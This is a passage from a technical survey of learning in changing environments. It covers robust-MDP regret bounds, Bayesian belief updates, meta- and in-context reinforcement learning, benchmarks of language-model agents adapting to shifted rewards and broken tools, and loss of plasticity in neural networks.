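The agent may also earn more than the benchmark. If action 1 happens to pay 0.8 throughout, an agent that sticks with it earns 8,000. It never learns that the lower limit is 0.4, but it doesn't need to, provided it would notice in time if the pay fell below 0.5.

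This example has only two actions, so an existing algorithm, Exp3, is enough. Exp3 has low static regret under adversarial rewards, and the best fixed action always earns at least the benchmark. Kosoy's approach is for problems with very many actions, where results from one action also give information about others.

In such problems, a range for the average reward is often hard to learn. Kosoy proved this for a family of limits very close to simple inequalities. If $D$ numbers describe an action, regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for $D=11$. The main results therefore assume limits that are equations, such as a fixed average number of leisure trips, and the agent usually has to observe more than its reward.

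Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps every hypothesis about the limits that fits the results so far and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward, which is what the best action earns in the worst case those limits allow. It then repeats that action until the average outcome rules out a substantial share of the other hypotheses. If the selected hypothesis is right, the agent earns the guaranteed reward. If the agent earns less, the results help to eliminate that hypothesis. In the traffic example, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

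### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy in hindsight, which is a higher standard than the guaranteed reward. An agent can meet this standard in a bandit problem with a few actions, but doing so in any reasonable time can become impossible when actions also affect future states.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved this for games against an opponent whose actions the agent can't see. Such an opponent has the same role as nature in a robust MDP. With $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, every algorithm has a worst-case static regret of at least the order of

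$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^{H}\,T},\;T\right\}$$

Their proof uses a kind of combination lock. Each step has two rooms, labelled 0 and 1, with one on the right path and the other on the wrong path. A single mistake puts the agent on the wrong path for the rest of the episode, and it earns a high reward only if it finishes on the right one. A secret code with one bit per step determines the correct action in room 0, and the opposite action is correct in room 1. The code never changes, so a fixed policy that follows it succeeds every time. But before each episode, the opponent randomly redraws which rooms are on the right path.

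If those rooms stayed the same, the agent could work out the code one step at a time by watching where each action leads. Here, either room is equally likely to follow any action, so the agent learns nothing until the final reward and has to guess the whole code at once. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million episodes.

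The guaranteed reward is a much easier target in this game. An opponent who knew the agent's policy could pick a code that the agent would enter with probability at most one in a million. No policy can guarantee a better chance than that, so an agent that never opens the lock has almost no regret. The weaker benchmark avoids penalising the agent for failing to learn something it had no practical way to learn, but it doesn't help the agent find the code.

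### When can an agent learn the limits?

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the approach to problems with states by treating each episode as one round. In each round, the agent chooses a policy for the episode, and the outcome is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

To find out when learning is possible, they adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models with ordinary probabilities. Here, a model assigns an ambiguity set to every action. The agent has an estimate of how the environment behaves and chooses how often to take each action. A model is a problem if it guarantees much more than the agent would earn and the agent's results would barely contradict it. The coefficient is the largest such shortfall under the agent's best mix of actions.

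Suppose the agent estimates that action 1 gives an average reward of 0.4 and action 2 gives 0.5, while under a rival model action 1 gives at least 0.8. If the agent only takes action 2, it never tests the rival model, and if that model is right, it gets at least 0.3 less per round than it could. The agent can avoid this by taking action 1 in a small share of rounds. If action 1 really gives 0.4, the results soon contradict the rival model, and the agent gets only 0.1 less in each of those rounds. The coefficient is therefore small in this example, but it is large when the agent can't distinguish between the important models without giving up a lot of reward.

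A single payoff can be consistent with many ambiguity sets. For example, a steady payoff of 0.8 fits a model that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure only how far the estimate lies outside a model's set, so they don't count a set as wrong for being wider than necessary.

The agent can still make another kind of error. Suppose that, under a true model, an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is always 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction is always too high but never violates the model.

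Their estimator limits both errors with an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the estimates fall outside its limits. Another bettor profits when the estimates imply more reward than the agent receives. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit reliably for long, because they would end up with more than the total wealth. This limits the total size of both errors.

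The agent's regret is at most about $2T$ times the coefficient, plus the total overestimate. Appel and Kosoy evaluate the coefficient at a precision $\varepsilon$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the agent can estimate the models well. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, regret grows as about $\sqrt{T}$. If it shrinks only as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, regret grows as about $T^{3/4}$. They also proved that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret within the order of $T^{q}$ for any $q$ below 1.

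### Faster learning, but far more computing

For a robust MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy guarantee a regret of the order of

$$H\sqrt{S^{3}A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound by Tian and colleagues was of the order of $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in long runs. Part of the difference is a matter of scale. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, while Appel and Kosoy assume that nature can always hold the expected total for an episode to 1. This accounts for one factor of $H$.

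The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with the number of states $S$. On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

Tian and colleagues' algorithm also runs fast, since it stores only a few numbers for each state and step. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

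Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* why the faster rate is difficult to get with a method that updates each state separately. Suppose the agent's loss in a state is 0 per episode for 990,000 episodes and then 1 per episode for the last 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01. An agent choosing its first step by this average would count a total loss of at most 100 over those last episodes, when the real loss is 10,000.

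Forgetting old results faster reduces the delay but makes the estimates noisier. Choosing how often to restart involves the same compromise. Even with the best memory length, regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$. Liu and colleagues proved this lower bound for one recent algorithm of this type, but not for every one.

Their own algorithm avoids the delay by keeping many complete tables, each predicting the future cost of every state. It evaluates each table by how consistent its predictions are with one another over whole episodes. Its regret is at most on the order of $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ is now the total number of states across all steps.

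However, the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. With two states at each of five steps and 1,000 episodes, the algorithm needs about $6\times10^{26}$ tables. Liu and colleagues achieve the faster rate in a related game, but they too leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve that rate.

The two benchmarks also differ in when the adversary chooses. In Appel and Kosoy's, nature responds to the agent's action, while in Liu and colleagues', the opponent has to commit before the agent acts. In the earlier coin-tossing example, randomising protected the agent only when the adversary had to commit first.

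### Learning from a simulator

Appel and Kosoy point out that most research on reinforcement learning in robust MDPs instead assumes that the agent trains by interacting with a *nominal* environment, usually a simulator, and that the ambiguity set is a ball around the simulator's probabilities. The agent uses its training data to estimate those probabilities, then plans for the worst environment in the ball. Its mistakes during training have no consequences in the real world, but the simulator has to be accurate enough for the ball to contain the real environment.

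This approach can fail when deployment produces outcomes that never occurred in training. Suppose a delivery robot's wheels never jam in the simulator but jam on 5% of real trips. Reversing might free the wheel or break the axle, depending on the real environment. The simulator is the same in both cases, so no amount of training or exploration in it can teach the agent whether to reverse when a wheel jams.

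What goes wrong depends on the distance used to define the ball. A ball based on the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simulator excludes every outcome that has zero probability there, including jams, so the worst-case return the agent calculates is not a guarantee against them. A ball based on the total difference in probabilities can include jams, but the agent has no data on what happens after one. If it assumes the lowest possible return after a jam, it may reject actions that could cause one even when recovery would be easy, and it still doesn't learn how to recover.

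An agent that learns in the real environment will encounter jams and can learn from them, but its mistakes there have real consequences. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) also studied learning from the actual robust MDP. In their problem, each action in a state has either one fixed distribution or an ambiguity set known in advance, so the agent mainly has to find out which actions an adversary can affect. Appel and Kosoy allow much more general sets, and the agent doesn't know them in advance.

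### Is a guaranteed minimum too low a target?

A critic could object that an agent may meet this benchmark and still do badly. In the example with two actions, a reward of 0.5 per round counts as success even if action 1 gives 0.9 in every round.

Appel and Kosoy reply that several models can be true at once. If action 1 always pays 0.9, the model with a range of 0.4 to 0.9 is true, and so is one that guarantees 0.9. An algorithm with low regret for every model it considers must come close to the highest reward that any true model guarantees, which here is 0.9 per round.

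This works if the agent's collection of models includes the narrower model. Adding models requires fairly little extra data, because the estimator's error grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the narrower limits must hold for the whole run. The table shows what happens over 10,000 rounds if action 2 always gives a reward of 0.55.

| Pay of action 1 | Original limits guarantee | Narrowest true limits guarantee | Best fixed action earns |
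|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.9 for 9,000 rounds, then 0.4 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 8,500 |

One bad period in ten lowers the strongest guarantee from 9,000 to 5,500. The reply therefore answers the objection for environments that are favourable throughout, but not for those that are favourable most of the time. The higher benchmark that Liu and colleagues use doesn't help, because it takes the worst case over only what the opponent actually did, which is still 5,500 in the second row.

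The critic is right for a problem this simple, because an algorithm with low static regret would earn close to 8,500. In problems with many states, the higher target may not be achievable, as the combination lock shows.

The guarantee is also only a minimum. Tian and colleagues show that their algorithm's lead over the guaranteed reward can grow in proportion to the number of episodes if the opponent falls short of its best play by at least a fixed amount in every episode.

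## Can an agent infer the current conditions from its own experience?

Kosoy's agent could learn only the limits on its environment, because the probabilities within those limits might differ every day. Many environments are more regular. A road is dry or icy, for example, and a robot carries a light or heavy load. After a change, an agent that already knows what works in each condition only has to work out which one holds now, and it may be able to infer that from its recent results.

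### Keeping a belief about hidden conditions

In a *hidden-parameter MDP*, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on one or a few numbers that the agent can't observe, such as the weight of a robot's load. These numbers differ between tasks but stay the same during a task. In a *hidden-mode MDP*, the environment switches at random among a few modes, such as rush hour and normal traffic, and each mode is an ordinary MDP.

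In both models the agent can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible condition, and update it by Bayes' rule after every result. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time in calm conditions and 30% of the time in rough ones. If $b$ is the agent's probability of calm conditions before a result and $b'$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{calm})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rough})}$$

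A success multiplies the odds of calm conditions by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. From even odds, one success raises the belief in calm conditions to 73%, and one failure lowers it to 22%.

Each result raises or lowers the log odds of calm conditions by a fixed amount. On average, the log odds rise by 0.53 per step in calm conditions and fall by 0.58 per step in rough ones. After 100 calm steps they stand at about 53, so an agent that assumes conditions never change needs about 92 rough steps to reverse its belief. After 1,000 calm steps, it needs about 920.

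An agent that allows for a 1% chance of change per step does much better. Before each update it replaces $b$ with $0.99b+0.01(1-b)$, so its belief in calm conditions never exceeds 99% before the next result. The natural logarithm of the odds is then at most 4.6, and average results in rough conditions cancel that in about 8 steps, however long the calm lasted. The correction also speeds up the fall, so 6 steps are often enough. DARLING's detector took about 30 tries to detect the same drop from 80% to 30%, but it wasn't given either rate in advance.

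But the agent may assume the wrong rate of change. The table shows how this affects the same example. The last column assumes a long run of successes beforehand, except in the top row, which assumes 100 average calm steps.

| Assumed chance of change per step | Average rough steps to reverse the belief | Failures in a row that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 after 100 calm steps | 43 |
| 1 in a million | At most about 24 | 11 |
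| 1 in 100 | At most about 8 | 4 |
| 1 in 5 | About 2 | 1 |

Assuming a rate that is 10,000 times too low only triples the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the rate. Assuming a rate that is much too high does more harm here. The agent in the bottom row stops believing that conditions are calm after a single failure, even though one try in five fails in calm conditions.

Agents that discount old results face the same compromise. In a simulation in *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), conditions shifted at step 500. An agent that reduced the weight of old results by 5% per step had noisy estimates but recovered quickly after the shift. An agent that reduced it by 0.1% per step had the smallest error before the shift but adapted slowly afterward.

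The agent's list of possible conditions must also include the actual one. Suppose the true success rate is 55%, halfway between calm and rough. The evidence from successes and failures then nearly cancels out on average, but if the agent assumes conditions never change, chance imbalances add up and push it away from even odds. After 100 steps, it has roughly a two in three chance of being more than 99% certain that conditions are calm or more than 99% certain that they are rough, although neither is true.

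### Planning with the belief

A belief tells the agent what is probably true, but it still has to decide whether finding out more is worth the cost. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* handles this by making the belief part of the state. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',b')\bigr]$$

where $P_b$ is the average of the transition probabilities under belief $b$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen where it landed. An action can now be valuable because of the belief it leads to.

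In the earlier example, the fast action gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds, which averages 8 in calm conditions and 3 in rough ones. The safe action always gives 6 and reveals nothing about the conditions. If calm and rough conditions are equally likely, the fast action averages 5.5, so an agent with one decision left should choose the safe action.

With two decisions left, the agent could try the fast action first and repeat it only if it succeeds. This gives an expected total of 11.85, still slightly less than the 12 from taking the safe action twice. With three decisions left, starting with the fast action gives an expected total of about 18.35, compared with 18 for taking the safe action throughout. The agent therefore explores when enough decisions remain to use what it learns, without needing a separate exploration bonus.

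If conditions can change, the same planning also leads the agent to retry rejected actions. Suppose a failure has lowered its belief in calm conditions to 22%, and it takes only the safe action from then on. With a 1% chance of change per step, its belief rises back to about 40% over the next 50 steps. If the run is long enough, trying the fast action again eventually becomes worthwhile.

Such a plan is hard to compute because the belief can take infinitely many values even when the environment has only a few states (a later section covers how hard).

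### Learning to infer

Computing exact beliefs and plans is practical only in small problems whose conditions the designer can write down. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to do something similar. In *recurrent meta-reinforcement learning*, which two groups introduced in 2016 (one under the name RL²), the designer uses many tasks to train a network that has a memory. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action and the reward that followed. Its memory lasts for a whole task, often several episodes, and starts empty in the next task.

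An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward per task. Training therefore favours early exploration when it leads to more reward later in the same task. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only through what it stores in memory.

VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) keeps the agent's belief about its current task separate from its policy. One network uses the agent's history to estimate a few hidden numbers and how uncertain each estimate is. This network is trained so that another network can use the numbers to predict the task's rewards and next states. The policy receives both the estimates and their uncertainty, so it can act more cautiously, or explore more, when the uncertainty is high.

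In both methods, the training tasks take the place of the prior. If conditions never change during a training task, training doesn't reward the network for discarding evidence, and the network may adapt as slowly as the agent that needs 920 steps to revise its belief. Run and Ding therefore suggest checking whether the training data contain cases in which useful evidence becomes misleading, and whether training rewards the network for changing its behaviour when that happens. Data from many tasks don't guarantee this, because conditions may stay fixed within each task.

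### Training across many simulators

A simulator can supply the variety of tasks that such training needs. In *domain randomisation*, the designer randomly samples the friction, masses, motor strengths and other properties for each simulated run, hoping that the real robot's properties lie within the sampled range.

A policy without memory must use one behaviour that is acceptable across the whole range of conditions. In the example above, with calm and rough conditions equally common, its best option is to play safe and earn 6 per decision in both. A policy with memory can infer which condition holds and then earn close to 8 in calm conditions and 6 in rough ones.

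OpenAI gave an early demonstration in 2018 with *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, which trained a policy entirely in randomised simulators to turn a block to requested positions with a robot hand. On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it failed, while a policy trained in a single unrandomised simulator reached a median of 0. Policies without memory also did much worse.

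In a 2019 follow-up, the hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. OpenAI tested it with a rubber glove on and, separately, with some of its fingers tied together. Training had included neither condition, and the hand could still turn the cube, though not as well.

*Rapid motor adaptation* (2021), by Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik, used a separate network to infer a four-legged robot's current conditions. In simulation, the policy first learned to walk while receiving a short code that summarised the true friction, load and motor strength. The separate network then learned to estimate this code from the last half second of movements and commands. On the real robot, where the true values were unavailable, the policy used these estimates without further training.

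A half-second memory soon loses evidence from before a change, but it also loses everything else that happened earlier. It therefore suits properties that affect every step, such as a heavy load, better than those that appear only occasionally. The inference is also limited by the training range. If a load shifts the robot's balance in a way that no simulated load did, the nearest code may produce the wrong movement, as in the case above with the 55% success rate.

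### Adapting through context

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes a whole sequence of past events, called its *context*, as input. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts its actions to the states, actions and rewards in its context. One training method, algorithm distillation, trains the network to imitate complete records of another algorithm learning a task, from its first mistakes to skilled behaviour.

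Run and Ding describe successful in-context learning as having the effect of a belief update followed by an average over policies:

$$\pi(a\mid o,C)=\int \pi^{*}_{\xi}(a\mid o)\,b(\xi\mid C)\,d\xi$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, $C$ the context, $\xi$ the hidden condition, $b(\xi\mid C)$ the belief and $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ the best policy when $\xi$ is known. This rule falls short of full Bayes-adaptive planning. Suppose that checking a thermometer slightly reduces reward and does nothing except reveal the temperature. An agent that already knew the temperature would never check it. Every policy in the average therefore gives checking a probability of zero, and so does the average, even when the reading would be valuable.

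*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that a transformer can in principle reach the best possible rate of dynamic regret in a changing environment. The network imitates MASTER, Wei and Luo's algorithm that runs learners at several time scales. One part of the network restricts the learner to recent stretches of history, and another clears the learner's records when a test signals a change. Over $T$ steps, the network's dynamic regret grows at essentially the rate that Wei and Luo claimed for MASTER.

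The result assumes that the underlying learner provides the optimistic estimates MASTER needs, and that a transformer of some size can imitate that learner as closely as desired. The network must also train on at least the order of $T^3\log T$ histories. For a run of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, that is about seven billion, ignoring constants. Its layers must also be much wider for longer runs. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models are large enough and train on enough data.

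Their general bound also contains a factor, omitted from the final rate, for how much the learned policy's choices differ from those of the algorithm it imitates. These differences multiply over the run, so a ratio of 1.01 per step becomes about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, and the bound grows with the square root of that, or about 145. The proof uses MASTER's guarantee, so the problems that Gerogiannis and colleagues reported also apply here.

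The accompanying experiments used a much smaller network and 100,000 training samples per setting. In one test, rewards rose sharply during two stretches of about 50 rounds. The rise appears to have affected all actions alike, which would leave the best action unchanged. In a harder test, a wave multiplied the rewards, so the best action became the worst and then the best again. The researchers trained the transformer on waves of 50 to 200 rounds, then tested it on waves of about 56 rounds, within that range, and about 40 rounds, outside it.

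In both tests the transformer did about as well as the standard algorithms and sometimes better. However, all the waves had the same shape and started at the same point, so the network may have learned this pattern rather than a general way to respond to change. The versions of MASTER in the comparison ran for at most 1,000 steps, far too few for their own tests to detect anything.

### When old evidence stays in the context

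A longer context gives a network more to learn from, but after the environment changes, some of it no longer matches current conditions. Run and Ding call an item in the context valid if the agent decides better with it than without it. Old evidence becomes valid again when an earlier condition returns, so age alone doesn't determine whether an item is valid.

The evidence is especially hard to judge when everything looks the same as before. *GLOVE* (2026), which deals with agents whose memories no longer match their environment, tests this in two ways. In a simulated online shop, a request for a "warm color" means yellow at first and red later, and only the reward reveals the difference. In a small grid game, the best goal becomes a poor one while the map stays the same, so an agent can still follow a remembered route to the old goal without being blocked.

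Many agents store past experience outside the context and retrieve a few items for each decision. If they retrieve the items most similar to the present situation, they may get experience from different conditions. If they retrieve the items with the highest rewards, they may get strategies that worked best before conditions changed. Retrieving the most recent items avoids both problems but loses what the agent learned about conditions that recur.

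Run and Ding propose tests to distinguish these failures, but their survey contains no results from them. The tester lets an agent collect useful experience under one condition, changes the condition, and then tests the agent in the same situation with different contexts. One context contains only current evidence, and another adds successful examples from before the change. The difference in reward between these two is the agent's *stale-context sensitivity*. If the agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step with the first context and 0.5 with the second, the old examples reduced its reward by 0.3 per step.

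The old examples should be convincing, such as records of high reward, because an agent can easily ignore weak evidence. The two contexts should otherwise match, including in length. The tester can also vary the amount of old history. If recovery takes longer with more of it, the agent is treating old results as evidence about the present, as the fixed-world agent did when its delay rose from 92 steps to 920. The tester can then bring back the first condition to see whether the agent has discarded too much.

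### Language models in changing games

A language-model agent works in much the same way when it acts repeatedly and sees the results in its context. But most language models weren't trained specifically for changing rewards, and they often stick with one option in simple bandit problems.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) measured how often models switched options after a loss when both options were equally good. With settings that made their answers nearly deterministic, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Repeating a choice after a loss doesn't reduce the expected reward when the options are equal, but the same tendency would delay an agent's response to a real change.

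Models that imitate human choices have shown this delay. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, with two options whose reward rates of 80% and 20% swapped after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the formerly better option, and in some runs not at all. In a similar test in *S1CogBench* (2026), its smaller version, Minitaur, chose the same option in all 800 trials. The probability it gave that option varied between 56% and 93%, so it did respond to results, but it always took the more probable option.

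Three other models in *S1CogBench* did adapt. They chose the new best option 37% to 55% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal, and 83% to 91% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Four others, including versions of Llama and Qwen, were still close to chance in those later trials, at 43% to 55%.

Language models do better when the rules are clear. In a card-sorting test, the player has to discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models tested except DeepSeek got more matches right than people did. Most of the models' mistakes, unlike people's, came from continuing to use the old rule.

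*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports even faster adaptation. In a task where several correct responses reverse together, models could change all of them after a single error, as people do. They did this only in sessions where they had learned that the responses were connected. In other sessions, they relearned each response gradually.

The belief update may explain part of the difference. If the correct answer under the old rule always succeeds, a single failure of that answer proves that the rule has changed. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, a failure might be bad luck, and the agent has to weigh several results. Performance on tests with clear rules is therefore a poor guide to how a model will cope with noisy rewards.

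### Language models at work

The software tools an agent uses can stop working without any change in their descriptions. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models a 90-turn scheduling session with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time. The reliable group changed without warning after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. To isolate the effect of a change, Ye split each session into branches, including one where the reliable group stayed the same.

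The table shows the share of turns from 41 to 65 in which the model completed its task, either with no change or after a change to a group that had never worked before. The accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, averaged over all branches.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new group | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt |
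|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most tasks despite its low accuracy because it usually called several groups at once, and a turn still counted if one of them worked. This protected it against changes but required extra calls. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early and keep using it. If that group was the wrong one, DeepSeek often didn't switch even after later failures.

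The adaptive prompt told the models to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. It helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek a lot and the other two very little. So these two stronger models could follow a good rule for handling change, but they didn't adopt it without being told to. The test has only 16 sessions per model with the standard prompt and 8 with the adaptive one, and it rewards exactly the behaviour the adaptive prompt describes.

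Failing to gather evidence may be a bigger problem than failing to use it. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents must discover rules that change without notice. Keeping the rules fixed raised scores by 6.2% on average, and by less than 1% for the weakest models, which struggled to learn even fixed rules. Giving agents evidence they would otherwise have had to look for helped more, with six of seven models improving, four of them by more than 15 points.

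Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, examined what happens after an agent finds evidence of the current conditions. They gave seven language models computer tasks in their original form and in a version that changed something a successful solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The change was there from the start, so the outdated evidence was in the models' training, not in their context. On the largest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%.

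Some of that drop could have come from the altered tasks being harder. But telling the models exactly what had changed, without saying how to deal with it, recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to work out the change.

Agents that noticed something was wrong did not always identify the cause. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 55%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had failed. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it also helped to create the altered tasks and judged the attempts.

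*EvoBelief* (2026) tries to make revision more reliable by having the agent write down rules about its environment and test them. In a simulated pair of rooms, one of three keys opened a door for 20 episodes, and then a different key did. When the old rule failed, the agent stopped using it, experimented again and found the new one. Its success rate then returned to its earlier level. Two comparison methods rarely solved the harder versions of the task. However, the researchers had used the same random set-ups while developing the agent, so these results may somewhat overstate its performance.

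Training can also help if it includes changed conditions. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on ordinary computer tasks. Its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on unaltered tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, success on altered tasks reached 28%, with almost no loss on unaltered tasks. It reached 38% when they also paired each altered task with its original and had the model label each step as, for instance, a diagnosis or a revision. On a harder set of tasks from another source, training on altered tasks helped much less, raising the success rate from about 3% to at most 5%.

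## Do neural networks stay able to learn after many changes?

Most of the language models in the previous section adapted with fixed weights, but an agent can instead keep training its network as conditions change. An agent that stores what it learns in a table can forget by resetting the entries to their starting values. But a network spreads what it learns over all its weights, and each round of training starts from the weights the last one produced.

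Neural networks can fail in two ways as conditions change. In *catastrophic forgetting*, training on new data overwrites earlier knowledge, so the network does badly when old conditions return. In *loss of plasticity*, the network becomes worse at learning anything new. A robot that forgets how to walk on ice but relearns it within an hour has kept its plasticity. Detecting changes would be of little use to a robot that had lost its plasticity, because it couldn't learn to walk on any new surface, however long it practised.

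### The ant on a changing floor

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed how severe the loss can be in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Their main reinforcement learning test trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The reward favoured fast forward movement and penalised large actions and hard contacts. Every 2 million steps, the researchers drew a new friction coefficient for the floor, between 0.02 and 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so about half the draws were below 0.2. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

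Standard PPO did well until the first change in friction, then kept getting worse. Better settings for its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. PPO largely maintained its performance when the researchers added *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, either alone or with their method, continual backpropagation.

Standard PPO collapsed even when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to the agent forgetting a good policy and then being unable to relearn one.

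An agent that walks badly also collects poor data, which makes the cause harder to isolate, so the researchers also ran tests with images. In one, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then two others, and so on. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a single-layer network, or worse. In another, a network learned five new classes of image at a time while still training on all the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a decline. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same images.

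### What changes inside the network

A network consists of layers of *units*. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error changes as that weight changes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training stops working.

Units can become *inactive*. A unit that uses the common ReLU function outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every input, the gradient is also zero, and training can't change the unit's incoming weights. In one network that Dohare and colleagues trained, up to 25% of the units had become inactive after 800 image tasks.

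Growing weights can slow a network's learning even when its learning rate stays the same. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. *SingularClip* (2026) points out that the gradient then shrinks by the same factor. If the weights double, the gradient halves, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size.

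The units can also lose *diversity*, so that many of them respond in nearly the same way. A common measure is the effective rank of a layer,

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's total variation along its $k$-th independent direction (strictly, the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them). Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

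Finally, a network may *overfit to early data*. Dohare and colleagues cite Nikishin and colleagues (2022), who found that many agents do better if they occasionally reset their network to random weights but keep their stored experience. The reset network learns more from the same data, so the old weights must be the problem.

### Which explanations have causal evidence?

These changes often occur together, so it is hard to tell causes from side effects. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examines several measures, including inactive units, weight size and feature rank, and finds that a higher value of each goes with more plasticity in some learning problems and less in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also finds that none of the earlier explanations covers every case it tests.

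The measures can distort one another. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) notes that inactive units receive no gradient, so a penalty on large weights shrinks their weights unopposed. A small average weight can therefore be a sign that much of the network has become inactive. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains several agents together, the standard method had a higher feature rank than the proposed one (about 9 to 10, compared with 7) but did not learn a better policy. The researchers suspect that noise from the standard method's many dormant units inflated its rank.

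Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added, then gave them new numbers to learn. Networks trained with a larger constant learned the new numbers less well, even though the task had not changed during the first stage. This matters for reinforcement learning because the values an agent has to predict can be large. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step with $\gamma=0.99$ has to predict values near 100, even if the values of its actions differ by only 1.

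Lyle and colleagues also varied how suddenly a task changed. In an image task, they replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, making smaller changes more often so that the total number of replacements stayed the same. Changes of 1% did very little harm, while complete changes did the most. Just after a sudden change, the error is large and many weight updates push a unit's sum in the same direction for every input, which can leave the unit inactive.

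The optimiser can add to the damage. PPO normally uses Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the average of the squares adjusts 100 times more slowly. If gradients suddenly become much larger and stay that way, the steps grow to about 6.6 times their usual size before the second average catches up. Setting both averages to adjust at the same speed prevents this, and this change delayed the ant's decline.

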